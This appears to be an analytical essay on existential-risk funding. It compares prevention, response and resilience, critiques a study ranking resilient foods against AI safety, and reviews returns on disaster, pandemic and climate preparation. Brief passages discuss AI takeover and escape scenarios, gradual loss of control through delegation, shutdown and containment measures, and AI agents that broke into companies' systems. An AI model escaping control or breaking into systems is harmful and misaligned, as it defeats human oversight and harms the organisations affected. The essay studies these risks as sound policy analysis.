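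Societies have handled ordinary technological accidents well. Bernardi points out in *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew, thanks to measures such as seat belts and speed limits, and to changing attitudes to drink-driving. Because road safety improved over decades of crashes that society as a whole survived, the comparison with AI suits misuse and accidents better than a hostile superintelligence.

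People could also lose control gradually, without any disaster to respond to. Bernardi and colleagues describe how institutions might replace directors, policymakers and military commanders with AI because each replacement seemed more efficient. People might then find the systems' work so hard to check that they relied on other AI systems to audit it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone is not an existential catastrophe, because people might keep the right to make decisions, the ability to replace the systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

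Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from important posts, much as competition authorities act against harmful corporate decisions. Agencies would still need the power and knowledge to do this, and both may shrink as dependence on AI grows. Keeping staff who are trained to do the work without AI might help by providing a fallback.

### Which layer do the measures belong to?

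Bernardi and colleagues sort measures by the stage of harm at which they act. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI more difficult or less attractive. Defence is meant to stop a harmful use, once it happens, from doing its first damage. Remedy limits the harm that follows the first damage. Against election manipulation, for example, a law against interference is avoidance, a tool that detects AI-generated videos is defence, and rerunning the election is a remedy.

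These categories do not match the three layers exactly, because the first damage can be much smaller than a catastrophe, and remedying it can prevent one. In the table, a catastrophe starts when an AI system, or someone using it, does large-scale damage.

| Measure | Type in the scheme of Bernardi and colleagues | Main layer in the three-layer framework |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Avoidance | Prevention |
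| Using AI to find and repair software flaws | Defence | Prevention, or response if an attack is already spreading |
| Requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions | Defence | Prevention |
| Backup power for hospitals | Remedy | Response |
| Plans for restarting a power grid | Remedy | Response, or resilience if the failure is worldwide |
| Removing harmful AI decision-makers | Remedy | Response |
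| Food supplies that would outlast a collapse of world trade | Remedy | Resilience |

Founders Pledge defines its layers much as Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors do, but it counts as resilience any measure that acts between the deployment of a dangerous system and the point where it becomes an existential threat. Most response measures in the three-layer framework fall within that period. Of Founders Pledge's seven suggestions, shutdown mechanisms, containment plans and training for officials who might face manipulation are mainly response. Keeping AI out of critical domains and giving misaligned systems reasons to cooperate are mainly prevention. Reducing other dangers an AI system might exploit, such as pandemics and nuclear war, could help at every layer. Only general disaster preparedness may belong mainly to resilience, and part of it is also response.

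Other programmes also group different kinds of work under "resilience". Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out the OpenAI Foundation's plans for "AI resilience", which cover biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Model safety is prevention. The biosecurity work includes both prevention (restricting access to dangerous materials) and response (detecting outbreaks and developing medicines). The work on young people falls outside the three layers. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* likewise places AI monitoring and incident response under "Societal Resilience".

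Cappelen and colleagues describe four main ways humanity might survive AI: scientific barriers stop its progress, governments ban dangerous research, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. None of the four involves people surviving a successful takeover and recovering from it, which is also missing from most of what organisations call AI resilience. A funder who thinks refuges would be useless against a hostile superintelligence can therefore still support most of that work.

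## What did the direct comparison of resilience with AI safety find?

Some resilience work has nothing to do with AI but competes with AI safety for the same donors. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much of humanity's long-term future a dollar would protect if spent on ways to produce food without sunlight, and compares that with a dollar spent on research to make AI safe. In the paper's models, the food work is usually more cost-effective, and its first dollars are more cost-effective by a wide margin. The result depends heavily on what would happen to civilisation after a nuclear war.

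### Food without sunlight

A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would burn many cities, and the smoke could block sunlight for five to ten years. A very large volcanic eruption or asteroid impact could do the same. The world stores only about half a year's food. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the war's survivors would starve if the darkness lasted five years. Storing enough food for everyone would be very expensive, and doing it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished in the meantime.

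Resilient foods are those that people could produce with little or no sunlight. Mushrooms grow on wood, factories can turn plant fibre into sugar, some bacteria make protein from natural gas, and seaweed tolerates dim light and cold. Most industry outside the target areas would still be working, so Denkenberger and colleagues think producers could expand quickly if they had prepared. The money in their study pays for research, development and planning before a disaster, not for the food itself. Under the three-layer definitions, this preparation is mostly resilience because it helps humanity recover from a catastrophe that is already global.

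Three of the four authors were associated with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which researches these foods. Two of the four had also published on AI safety.

### How the models work

The study uses Monte Carlo models, in which each uncertain input has a range of values instead of a single figure. The computer draws a value for every input, calculates the cost-effectiveness of food work and of AI safety, and repeats this up to 32,000 times. The study then compares the two averages and counts how often food work was more cost-effective.

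The model has two versions. For the survey model, Denkenberger chose some inputs and took others from a survey of global catastrophe researchers. For the expert model, his co-author Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied the inputs. Both cover nuclear war and smaller disasters that suddenly cut the world's food production by about 10%. The table gives the average of each input.

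| Input | Survey model | Expert model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of humanity's future lost to such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparation removes | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a 10% food shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
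| Share of humanity's future lost to a shortfall | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss the preparation removes | 30% | 30% |

In the survey model, a yearly chance of 0.6% adds up to about 12% over 20 years. Multiplying that by 42% gives an expected loss of about 5% of humanity's future, and preparation removes 30% of that loss, or 1.5% of the future. The same calculation for food shortfalls gives another 2.3%. Both models also subtract a small amount for moral hazard.

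The AI side is the same in both versions. It puts the existential risk from AI over the next century at roughly 5%. It assumes that about 500 people will be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. Because returns diminish, the first extra researcher achieves about 1.4 times the average for the next 500. Each new researcher also draws in others, so hiring one eventually adds 2.3. A career costs $6 million. Together, these averages imply that $6 million removes about 0.02% of the risk from AI, which is one part in 100,000 of humanity's future. Five hundred careers cost $3 billion, and the study estimates the value of the next dollar for AI safety at that level of spending.

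The results below come from the study's tables and text because copies of its abstract give different figures. A ratio of 6 means a dollar spent on food work protects, on average, six times as much of the future as a dollar spent on AI safety.

| Dollar spent on food work | Survey model: ratio | Survey model: chance of beating AI safety | Expert model: ratio | Expert model: chance of beating AI safety |
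|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average dollar | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 3 | 93% |

For the last of these ratios in the expert model, the study's text gives 3 and its table 4.

The ratios are hard to reconcile with the inputs. Multiplying the survey model's averages makes the average dollar spent on food work well over 100 times as effective as one spent on AI safety, not 20 times. The ranges that Denkenberger and colleagues print for the two kinds of work also differ by a factor of about 140 at their midpoints. They do not explain the difference, but they warn that the ratios are sensitive to how widely the inputs vary, and they trust the percentages more. Those percentages cover only uncertainty about the inputs, and they expect errors in the models' structure and the difficulty of predicting the far future to lower their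 confidence considerably.

### The first dollar and the last

The gap between the first dollar and the last comes from assuming logarithmic returns, which makes the marginal return inversely proportional to the total already spent. The paper puts past spending on resilient foods at under $1 million, so the next dollar should achieve about 80 times as much as one spent after the total has reached $80 million. The survey model's ratios of 400 and 6 differ by roughly that factor. In the expert model the programme costs only $40 million, so the gap is smaller.

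The ratios for the first and last dollars depend heavily on how much is assumed to have been spent already. Denkenberger and colleagues note that companies may have spent tens of millions of dollars on mushrooms and gas-eating bacteria for ordinary commercial reasons. If $20 million of this counts as preparation, and the programme still costs another $80 million and achieves as much as before, the ratio in the survey model falls from about 400 to about 50 for the first dollar and rises from 6 to about 10 for the last. The average dollar's ratio stays at 20, because the assumption about returns only affects how the programme's total benefit is divided among the dollars.

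The study estimates the value of AI safety work at the level of spending the authors expect that field to reach, but estimates the value of the first dollar for food at the level donors have spent so far. The authors justify this by arguing that AI safety already has large sums committed to it, whereas the food work might happen much later or never without new donors. If other donors would eventually pay for the food programme anyway, an early gift mostly brings it forward. In that case, apart from the benefit of being ready sooner, the last-dollar ratios of 6 and 3 are a better guide than the first-dollar ratios of 400 and 100.

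In 2023 The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published three experts' assessments of the study. One of them, the cost-effectiveness analyst Alex Bates, doubted that returns could be logarithmic. He argued that if the money pays for inventing a food, spending achieves nothing until the invention works, and then the whole benefit arrives at once. The authors replied that the programme consists of separate research, planning and pilot projects, some of which are cheap and useful by themselves. The study gives the example of making national leaders aware of the foods, so that countries could start production even without further research. This reply makes sense for the first few million dollars, but it is less convincing for pilot plants, which may have to reach a minimum size before anyone learns much from them.

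### Who supplied the numbers

ALLFED sent its survey to 32 researchers, and eight replied. Two of the eight had co-written the study, and four were affiliated with ALLFED. The questions may also have influenced the answers, because they asked how much nuclear war would reduce humanity's potential and how much food research would lessen that loss, without suggesting that either figure might be zero. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge these problems and expect them to make food work look better than it is. Bates suggested rerunning the analysis without the authors and their colleagues.

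The survey's estimate of the harm from a sudden 10% food shortfall is especially hard to believe. Respondents put the average loss at 13% of humanity's future. The survey gave as an example the eruption that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816, but people survived that and went on to industrialise. At 3% a year, the world should expect about three shortfalls per century, which together would mean a loss of about a third of humanity's future. Yet in the AI half of the same model, existential risk from all causes is 16% per century. The shortfall estimate matters because shortfalls account for about half of the benefit of food work in the survey model. The expert model does not have this problem, since Sandberg put the loss at 0.03%.

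However, the expert model is not much of an independent check. Bates called it effectively another survey with one respondent, Sandberg, who was also an author. The authors replied that Sandberg had not seen the survey model's inputs, but they accepted that people in such a small field may have been influenced by the same earlier estimates.

Bates also thought it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could remove so much of the harm from a nuclear war. He pointed out that the study seemed to leave out the cost of spreading the knowledge and obtaining raw materials, and to assume that distribution networks would survive. The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. If the same benefit cost four times as much, the average dollar's ratio would fall from 20 to 5 in the survey model and from 10 to 2.5 in the expert model.

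His broadest objection was to using AI safety as the benchmark. A weak case for food work could look strong if the case for AI safety were even weaker, so he would have compared each with doing nothing. He concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to food based on this study alone. The researchers replied that they had never meant to take money from AI safety, and had chosen it for the comparison because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk.

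The other two evaluators were more favourable. Anca Hanea, who specialises in expert judgement, found the study clear but noted that it did not test whether a different model structure would change the result. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist and former colleague of Sandberg's, called the model an important contribution but did not assess its methods. Bates gave the study an overall rating of 40 out of 100, Hanea gave it 80 and Janzwood gave it 65.

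Denkenberger and colleagues tested how easily the inputs could reverse their conclusion. They set the most important ones to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AI safety came out ahead, which took three inputs in the survey model and five in the expert model. Bates replied that an input's true value might lie outside its range. The test also covers only the first dollar, for which resilience leads by a factor of 400 or 100. For the last dollar in the expert model, resilience leads by a factor of 3, and changing one input is enough to reverse the result.

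### Would civilisation recover?

That input is the share of humanity's future that a nuclear war would destroy, estimated at 42% in the survey and 7% by Sandberg. In the expert model, nearly all the benefit comes from nuclear war, so the ratios change in proportion to this share. The last dollar spent on food does less good than AI safety spending if the share is below about 2.3%. The threshold is 0.7% for the average dollar and 0.07% for the first.

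Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* falls between the last two. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in a thousand over the next century. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war is 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 39%, so Ord's figure implies that such a war would destroy about 0.25% of humanity's future on average. In the expert model, the first dollar for food would then do nearly four times as much good as AI safety, the average dollar about a third as much and the last dollar about a tenth. Ord also put the risk from AI at one in ten, about twice the study's figure. With that estimate, the first dollar for food would do only about twice as much good as AI safety. But his figure for nuclear war excludes the way war between great powers makes other existential catastrophes more likely, which he treats separately.

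A nuclear war could ruin humanity's future by killing everyone, by leaving survivors who never rebuild, or by leading to a lasting but much worse civilisation. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied the first possibility, thinks a catastrophe that killed 90% of people, destroyed much infrastructure and caused a nuclear winter would be very unlikely to lead to extinction within about a generation. Survivors could live on leftover supplies while they learned to fish and farm. She thinks extinction would be fairly unlikely even if 99.99% of people died, leaving 800,000. Her best guess is that it becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000.

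Rodriguez's argument rests partly on the survivors living in many scattered groups. If eight million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group independently had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99^800, or about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same 99% chance, it is 45%, though Rodriguez doubts that such large groups would be so likely to fail. These calculations would be far too optimistic if a danger reached every group at once, such as a climate too cold for crops anywhere, but she thinks almost any catastrophe would affect some regions much less than others. She calls her work a first step, and it does not cover permanent stagnation or a lasting dystopia.

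Rebuilding is harder to assess. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died. The eighty million survivors would still have many of today's tools, buildings and books. His main worry is that easily accessible coal is running out, and survivors might need it to industrialise again.

Jehn (2024) made a more recent estimate in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, using archaeological and historical data on how long each stage of development has typically taken. Going from hunting and gathering to farming took about 2,000 years, from early farming to a complex pre-industrial society about 2,500, and from there to a modern economy about 500. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. Jehn thinks survivors would probably return to pre-industrial levels but is unsure whether they would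 industrialise again. Industrialisation may have happened independently only once, in Britain, and much of the easily mined coal and ore has gone, although survivors could melt down metal from the ruins.

A delay of 5,000 years would take up only a small part of a future lasting millions of years. It would expose a weakened humanity to natural disasters for longer, but at Ord's rate of one in 10,000 per century, the natural risk over 50 centuries adds up to about 0.5%. People without modern technology might be more vulnerable than that rate suggests, but 0.5% is far below both 7% and 42%. Anyone who accepts those higher figures therefore has to expect either that recovery often fails or that the recovered world is much worse.

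Haydn Belfield takes the second possibility seriously. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he said his chapter in *How Worlds Collapse* concludes that both extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are unlikely, though he does not rule them out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, because they could be much worse for future progress than today's. ALLFED asked its survey respondents to include such effects, which may partly explain their high answers. There is hardly any evidence on how large these effects would be. Sandberg's 7% is therefore defensible for someone who gives them substantial weight, but the survey's 42% looks too high.

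The lives that food work would save are a separate justification for it. Denkenberger and colleagues cite estimates that preparing for 10% food shortfalls would save lives today at $0.20 to $400 each, while AI safety would save them at $16 to $12,000 each. Even if those figures are several times too low, a funder who wants to prevent deaths in global catastrophes could choose food work while believing that civilisation would almost certainly recover.

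### Losing electricity and industry

Five months earlier, the same four authors had published a companion study, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), on disasters that would stop industry across the world or in a large region. A solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere or a coordinated cyberattack could disable power grids, and a severe pandemic could keep too many people from work. The study also mentions that people might deliberately cut off the world's electricity to stop an AI system that had escaped control. Preparation for a world without industry could therefore also support the drastic shutdowns that Gruetzemacher discusses.

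The programme would cost about $30 million in one model and $50 million in the other. Around $5 million of this would buy a backup radio network of ten large stations able to transmit across oceans and 4,000 receivers with their own power. About 80% of the world's population would be able to reach a receiver within a day without motor vehicles. The rest of the money would pay for planning where people should go, and for writing and testing instructions for tasks such as making water safe and building farm tools by hand.

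The first model used a poll of the audience at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. On average, the audience thought that humanity would lose 16% of its future if industry were lost globally, and their answers implied that $30 million of preparation would remove 40% of that loss. Sandberg, who supplied the second model's inputs, put the loss at 7% and thought preparation would remove only 3% of it.

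| Dollar spent on preparing for loss of industry | Poll model: ratio | Poll model: chance of beating AI safety | Sandberg's model: ratio | Sandberg's model: chance of beating AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dollar | 5,000 | over 99% | 20 | 99% |
| Average dollar | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| Last dollar | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |

In Sandberg's model, the average dollar spent on resilience has a 76% chance of doing more good than a dollar spent on AI safety, but does only a fifth as much good on average. Both can be true because estimates of the benefit of AI safety work vary widely and include a small chance of an enormous benefit. Suppose one project always saves one life, while another has a 10% chance of saving 100 lives and otherwise saves none. The first project does better nine times out of ten, but the second saves ten times as many lives on average. A funder who follows expected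 value should look at the ratios in both studies, even though the studies describe the percentages as more robust.

The two studies are not independent evidence, because they share authors and most of the AI model, and both assume logarithmic returns from a very small starting budget. They agree that the first few million dollars spent on neglected preparation can be excellent value. On Sandberg's inputs, the full food programme is worth funding ahead of more AI safety work, but the full programme for loss of industry is not.

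### What has changed since 2022

The comparison's inputs on AI are now mainly of historical interest. Its example of AI becoming more general was GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and its estimate of spending on AI safety was about $10 million a year. By 2026, AI agents were carrying out long tasks on their own and had broken into real companies' systems.

Faster progress in AI weakens the case for food work. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that food preparation would stop being useful once AI can do every human task, because such AI would either destroy humanity or provide far better technology. If such AI is ten years away, the benefit of food work falls by half in the survey model, which assumed 20 years, and by about 87% in the expert model, which assumed 75. A higher estimate of the risk from AI also favours AI safety. Doubling the estimate from about 5% to 10% halves every ratio.

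With both changes, the survey model's ratios become about 100 for the first dollar, 5 for the average dollar and 1.5 for the last. In the expert model they become about 7, 0.7 and 0.2. If Ord's estimate for nuclear war also replaces Sandberg's 7%, even the first dollar for food does about a quarter as much good as a dollar for AI safety.

Other changes favour food work. The study came out on 23 February 2022, the day before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The survey model counts only nuclear wars between the United States and Russia that begin by mistake, so it leaves out deliberate escalation and any war involving China. Doubling the yearly chance of war would double the ratios in the expert model and raise those in the survey model by about half. AI companies now do a great deal of safety work too. If total spending on AI safety has passed $3 billion, the next dollar spent on it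 buys less than the study assumed, and at $6 billion it would buy half as much.

The least certain AI input is still the estimate that doubling AI safety work would avert 3% of bad outcomes. The study gives a range of 0.1% to 10%, and the incidents of 2026 do little to narrow it because they do not show how much further research would reduce the risk from far more capable systems. Using 10% instead of 3% would lower all the ratios by about 70%.

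### Two risks, not two layers

Even if the numbers were reliable, they would not show that resilience is a better use of money than prevention. The study compares resilience against one risk with prevention of another, so food work could rank higher because preparation is neglected, because nuclear war is likely, or because AI safety research achieves little. A fair test would compare food work with efforts to prevent nuclear war.

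Denkenberger and colleagues do not model those efforts, but they note that preventing nuclear war already receives billions of dollars a year. Suppose it receives $1 billion a year, or $20 billion over the 20 years for which the survey model expects food preparation to stay useful. Another $100 million would raise that total by 0.5%. If each doubling of spending halved the chance of war, a generous assumption, the extra money would lower the chance by about 0.5% of its present level. According to the two models, food work would remove 20% to 30% of the long-term loss from a war. Even if it removed only 1%, it would reduce the existential risk from nuclear war by about twice as much as further prevention would. Prevention would also spare people the war itself.

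This comparison supports Mengesha's claim about additional effort in the case of nuclear war, where prevention has received far more money than resilience. It does not extend to AI, because neither study includes a measure for containing or surviving an AI catastrophe.

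## What do disasters, pandemics and climate policy show about returns on preparation?

The food study had to rely on judgements about what would follow a nuclear war, but floods, storms and epidemics happen often enough for researchers to measure the losses, or at least model them from records. Many studies of these disasters report a benefit-cost ratio, which is the losses a measure avoids divided by what it costs. The ratios are often high, but most are averages, and the highest are for measures that prevent damage altogether.

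### The same words for different layers

Each field has its own vocabulary, and "mitigation" has opposite meanings in two of them.

| Field | Term | Meaning in that field | Nearest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters | Mitigation | Stronger buildings, floodwalls, moving homes off floodplains | Prevention or response |
| Disasters | Relief | Aid and compensation afterwards | Response, where it limits further harm |
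| Pandemics | Primary prevention | Fewer viruses passing from animals to people | Prevention |
| Pandemics | Preparedness and response | Detection, vaccines, treatment | Response |
| Climate | Mitigation | Lower emissions | Prevention |
| Climate | Adaptation | Sea walls, hardier crops | Response, and resilience in the worst cases |

The first row has two answers because nobody can stop a hurricane, but a floodwall can protect a town from flooding. The floodwall is preparation if the catastrophe is the hurricane, and prevention if the catastrophe is the flooded town. Either way, it keeps damage from happening, whereas rescue crews and emergency plans limit damage that has already begun.

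### Fifteen dollars for one

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American federal spending with later disaster damage, county by county. They separated relief, mostly payments to people with losses, from preparedness, which included flood control, training and planning. Between 1985 and 2004 the government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

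They estimated how damage in one presidential election cycle varied with preparedness spending in the previous two, allowing for lasting differences between counties, nationwide changes over time, earlier damage and earlier relief. A 1% increase in preparedness spending went with a 0.105% fall in damage. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles. Spending 1% more, or $6.7 million, therefore saved about $49 million in damage, or $7.37 for each extra dollar.

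The study's better-known figure of $15 adds savings in later cycles. Healy and Malhotra assumed an interest rate of 4% a year and that the works lose 6% of their effect each year, which makes each cycle's saving worth about 68% of the one before:

7.37 × (0.68 + 0.68² + 0.68³ + …) ≈ 15

The damage data support only the $7.37, and not precisely. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13.

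Healy and Malhotra warn that their estimate is an average over the projects the government chose to fund, and that the best unfunded project would probably return somewhat less. If the 0.105% relationship held at higher spending, doubling the budget would cut the return on the next dollar from $7.37 to about $3.40 per cycle, which would still be a good investment.

When Healy and Malhotra looked separately at spending to improve disaster response, such as training for emergency crews, they found no significant effect on damage. Their damage figures cover only property and crops, so they don't count any lives that better-trained crews saved.

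The study also suggests why such good opportunities remained. The president's party gained votes where relief spending rose, at about $27,000 per vote, but voters did not reward preparedness. Officials could therefore neglect preparedness without judging it poor value. However, Healy and Malhotra did not estimate how much relief helps its recipients, so the $15 figure does not show how much better preparedness is than relief.

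### What the averages hide

The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020) models the losses that stronger construction would avoid in the United States. It estimates that federal mitigation grants since 1995 cost $27 billion and will eventually save $160 billion, about $6 for each dollar spent. Its figures for new buildings are more useful for judging marginal returns because they cover two successive steps. The table gives costs and savings for one year's new construction.

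| Hazard | From 1990 standards to the 2018 code | Beyond the 2015 code |
|---|---|---|
| River flooding | $90 million saves $550 million (6:1) | $900 million saves $4.2 billion (5:1) |
| Hurricane wind | $540 million saves $5.6 billion (10:1) | $720 million saves $3.8 billion (5:1) |
| Earthquake | $600 million saves $7 billion (12:1) | $1.2 billion saves $4.3 billion (4:1) |

Even the second column overstates the return on the last dollar spent. For hurricane wind, the institute chose the strictest design at which each increase in strength still paid for itself. The whole step saves an average of $5 per dollar spent, but the next increase would cost more than it saved.

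The ratios also depend on which losses the analyst counts. Federal grants to reduce wind damage, through measures such as safe rooms and shutters, cost $13.6 billion and should save $70 billion. About $62 billion of that is the value placed on avoided deaths, injuries and psychological trauma. The $3.5 billion saved on property would cover only about a quarter of the cost.

The institute lists the benefit-cost ratios of business continuity plans and warning systems among its open questions. Both are response measures, so the main American evidence on disaster mitigation is of little use for estimating the returns on response.

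The Texas study of floodwalls, *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience*, gives enough detail to calculate the return on each part of a budget. It models 3,752 hospitals and nursing homes under 27 storms, which are based on storms from 1993 to 2018 but have heavier rainfall. In the table, a planner spends each budget in the way that minimises economic losses.

| Floodwall budget | Average loss per storm | Loss avoided per storm by each dollar added since the previous row |
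|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,032 million | – |
| $50 million | $555 million | $9.54 |
| $100 million | $431 million | $2.48 |
| $200 million | $285 million | $1.46 |
| $300 million | $202 million | $0.83 |
| $600 million | $10 million | $0.64 |
| $619 million | $0 | $0.54 |

In an average storm, each dollar spent after the first $200 million avoids less than a dollar of losses, but it can still be worth spending because storms recur. The historical record contains about one storm a year, so at that rate even the last dollar would pay for itself in about two years. In the model, no building has flood protection yet. Where owners have already built walls, some of the opportunities to avoid $9.54 of losses per dollar are gone.

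Planning for the average flood is a costly mistake. Most storms leave a given building dry, so its average flood depth is low. A planner who protected each building only to that depth would leave losses at about $766 million per storm, whether the budget was $50 million or $600 million.

### Stopping outbreaks or shortening them

Some researchers think pandemic policy neglects prevention. *Prevention of zoonotic spillover* argues that funders such as the World Bank's Pandemic Fund concentrate on detecting and containing human illness, and give too little priority to preventing spillover, the passage of a virus from animals to people.

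Bernstein, Ando and colleagues (2022), in *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics*, estimated the value of stopping outbreaks at their source. They listed every new virus since 1918 that had spread from animals and killed at least ten people, and fitted a statistical distribution to the deaths, scaled to today's population. The distribution implies an average of 3.3 million deaths a year, or a yearly loss of $350 billion at $107,000 per life, the lowest value they used. They propose monitoring animal viruses, controlling the wildlife trade and slowing deforestation. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Primary pandemic prevention costs 5% of lives lost every year* estimates that these measures would cost about $20 billion a year.

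At those figures, the measures would pay for themselves if they cut expected deaths by about 6%. But most of the expected deaths come from the 1918 influenza. Without it, the average falls to 0.4 million a year, and the measures would have to prevent about half of those deaths to break even. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* objects to including an epidemic from before antibiotics. Yet leaving out the 1918 influenza removes the kind of rare event that does the most harm. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, modelled influenza pandemics alone and estimated an average of 720,000 deaths a year.

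Bernstein and colleagues add $212 billion a year for lost income, but this figure appears to rest on a misreading. They cite Fan and colleagues for a loss of 0.6% of world income from each outbreak, but Fan and colleagues give 0.6% as the expected loss per year, and their figure already includes the value of lives lost.

More importantly, none of these figures measures how much prevention would reduce the number of pandemics. *Infection threat shapes our social instincts* reports an earlier calculation by Dobson and colleagues, in which prevention costing up to $31 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the chance of another pandemic in the next year by about a quarter. Nobody had observed prevention achieving that reduction. Bernstein and colleagues themselves accept that some spillover is inevitable.

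Estimates of the benefits of faster vaccines rest on better evidence, because Covid-19 showed how vaccination changes a pandemic. The 100 Days Mission, which Britain launched in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of scientists recognising a dangerous new pathogen. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) simulated the effect of meeting that target for Covid-19. According to Immunization Economics' summary of the study (2024), it would have averted 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 11.01 million with more manufacturing capacity and stronger health systems.

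This describes a pandemic that did happen. If the chance of another one were 2% a year, the expected saving would be about 167,000 lives a year. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) includes the probability of a pandemic in its estimates. It proposes spending $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards, so that manufacturers could supply vaccine for 70% of the world's people within six months. The expected net gain is more than $500 billion, compared with waiting for a pandemic before investing. Governments have been slow to act on such estimates. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), by CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, still describes the financing as fragmented.

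*Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* gives returns of 10:1 to 11:1 for prevention at source, 2:1 to 5:1 for vaccine research and 2:1 to 3:1 for rapid response. These returns are hard to rank because the first comes from a United Nations agency's cost-benefit model, the second from an analysis of vaccine projects and the third from studies of particular outbreaks. The cost of preparedness is also uncertain. *The costs of improving health emergency preparedness* found worldwide estimates ranging from $1.6 billion to $43 billion a year, partly because the studies covered different activities.

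Comparing proportional reductions avoids some of these problems. A vaccine in 100 days would have prevented roughly half of the about 15 million excess deaths that the World Health Organization estimates for 2020 and 2021. Prevention at source would have to halve the frequency of pandemics like Covid-19 to save as many lives. It would also avoid the lockdowns and illness that come before any vaccine.

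### Did prepared countries do better?

Covid-19 also tested whether general preparedness helps. The 2019 Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries and ranked the United States first and Britain second, but both later had high death rates. In 2022 the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators reported in *The Lancet* that, across 177 countries, such scores had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another. But a 2023 analysis by Ledesma and colleagues in *BMJ Global Health* adjusted for unreported deaths and for age differences between countries, and found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality.

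The scores may therefore have some value, but they are a poor guide to how a particular government will act. The index could record that a country had laboratories and plans, but it was harder to score whether its leaders would use them and whether the public would cooperate.

### Emission cuts and adaptation

Climate economists have gone further than researchers in the other two fields in using one model to choose between layers. AD-DICE, which Kelly de Bruin, Rob Dellink and Richard Tol published in 2009, links the world economy to the climate and lets a planner choose both emission cuts and adaptation. In its results, adaptation avoids most of the potential costs of climate change in earlier periods, and emission cuts avoid most of them later. The climate responds slowly to emissions, so cuts made today mainly protect people decades from now, while a sea wall can help as soon as it is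 finished.

Like better wiring and sprinklers in a warehouse, emission cuts and adaptation each lower the return on the other, and a simplified calculation shows by how much. Let G be the damage without adaptation, P the share of it that adaptation removes, and kP² the cost of adapting. The total loss is

G(1 − P) + kP²

and it is lowest when P = G/2k. Suppose that G and k are both 4% of income. The best plan then removes half the damage and brings the total loss down from 4% to 3%. If emission cuts halve G to 2%, the best plan removes only a quarter of the damage, and the total is 1.75%. The cuts save 2 percentage points if nobody adapts but only 1.25 if people adapt well. Adaptation saves one point without the cuts and a quarter of a point with them.

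An estimate for either layer will therefore be too high if it ignores the other. This error is separate from moral hazard, in which people cut emissions less than they should because they feel protected.

### How much carries over to existential risk

These benefit-cost ratios do not carry over to existential risk. They are based on losses that recur and that society survives, so a floodwall can repay its cost over many storms and engineers can check the estimate after each one. There is no record of existential catastrophes to average. A measure can also save $15 of property for every dollar spent and leave the chance of extinction unchanged. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* therefore assesses ordinary outbreaks, disasters and existential risks separately. It reports no known quantitative assessment of how far American health-security spending, projected at almost $13 billion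 for 2017, had reduced the chance of even a natural pandemic.

Extrapolating from smaller events is also unreliable. Bernstein and colleagues' estimate changes about eightfold depending on whether it includes one influenza pandemic, and an existential catastrophe would be far more severe than anything in their data.

Diminishing returns probably carry over to existential risk, and so does the value of starting work in a neglected layer, if someone knows a measure that works. Engineers knew how to build floodwalls long before Texas needed more of them, but they have no proven way to contain a hostile AI system. Preparation is also not always the neglected layer. American disaster policy neglected it, but pandemic policy may be neglecting prevention at source. The best mix of prevention and preparation also depends on the hazard and on how soon each measure takes effect, as the climate model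 shows.

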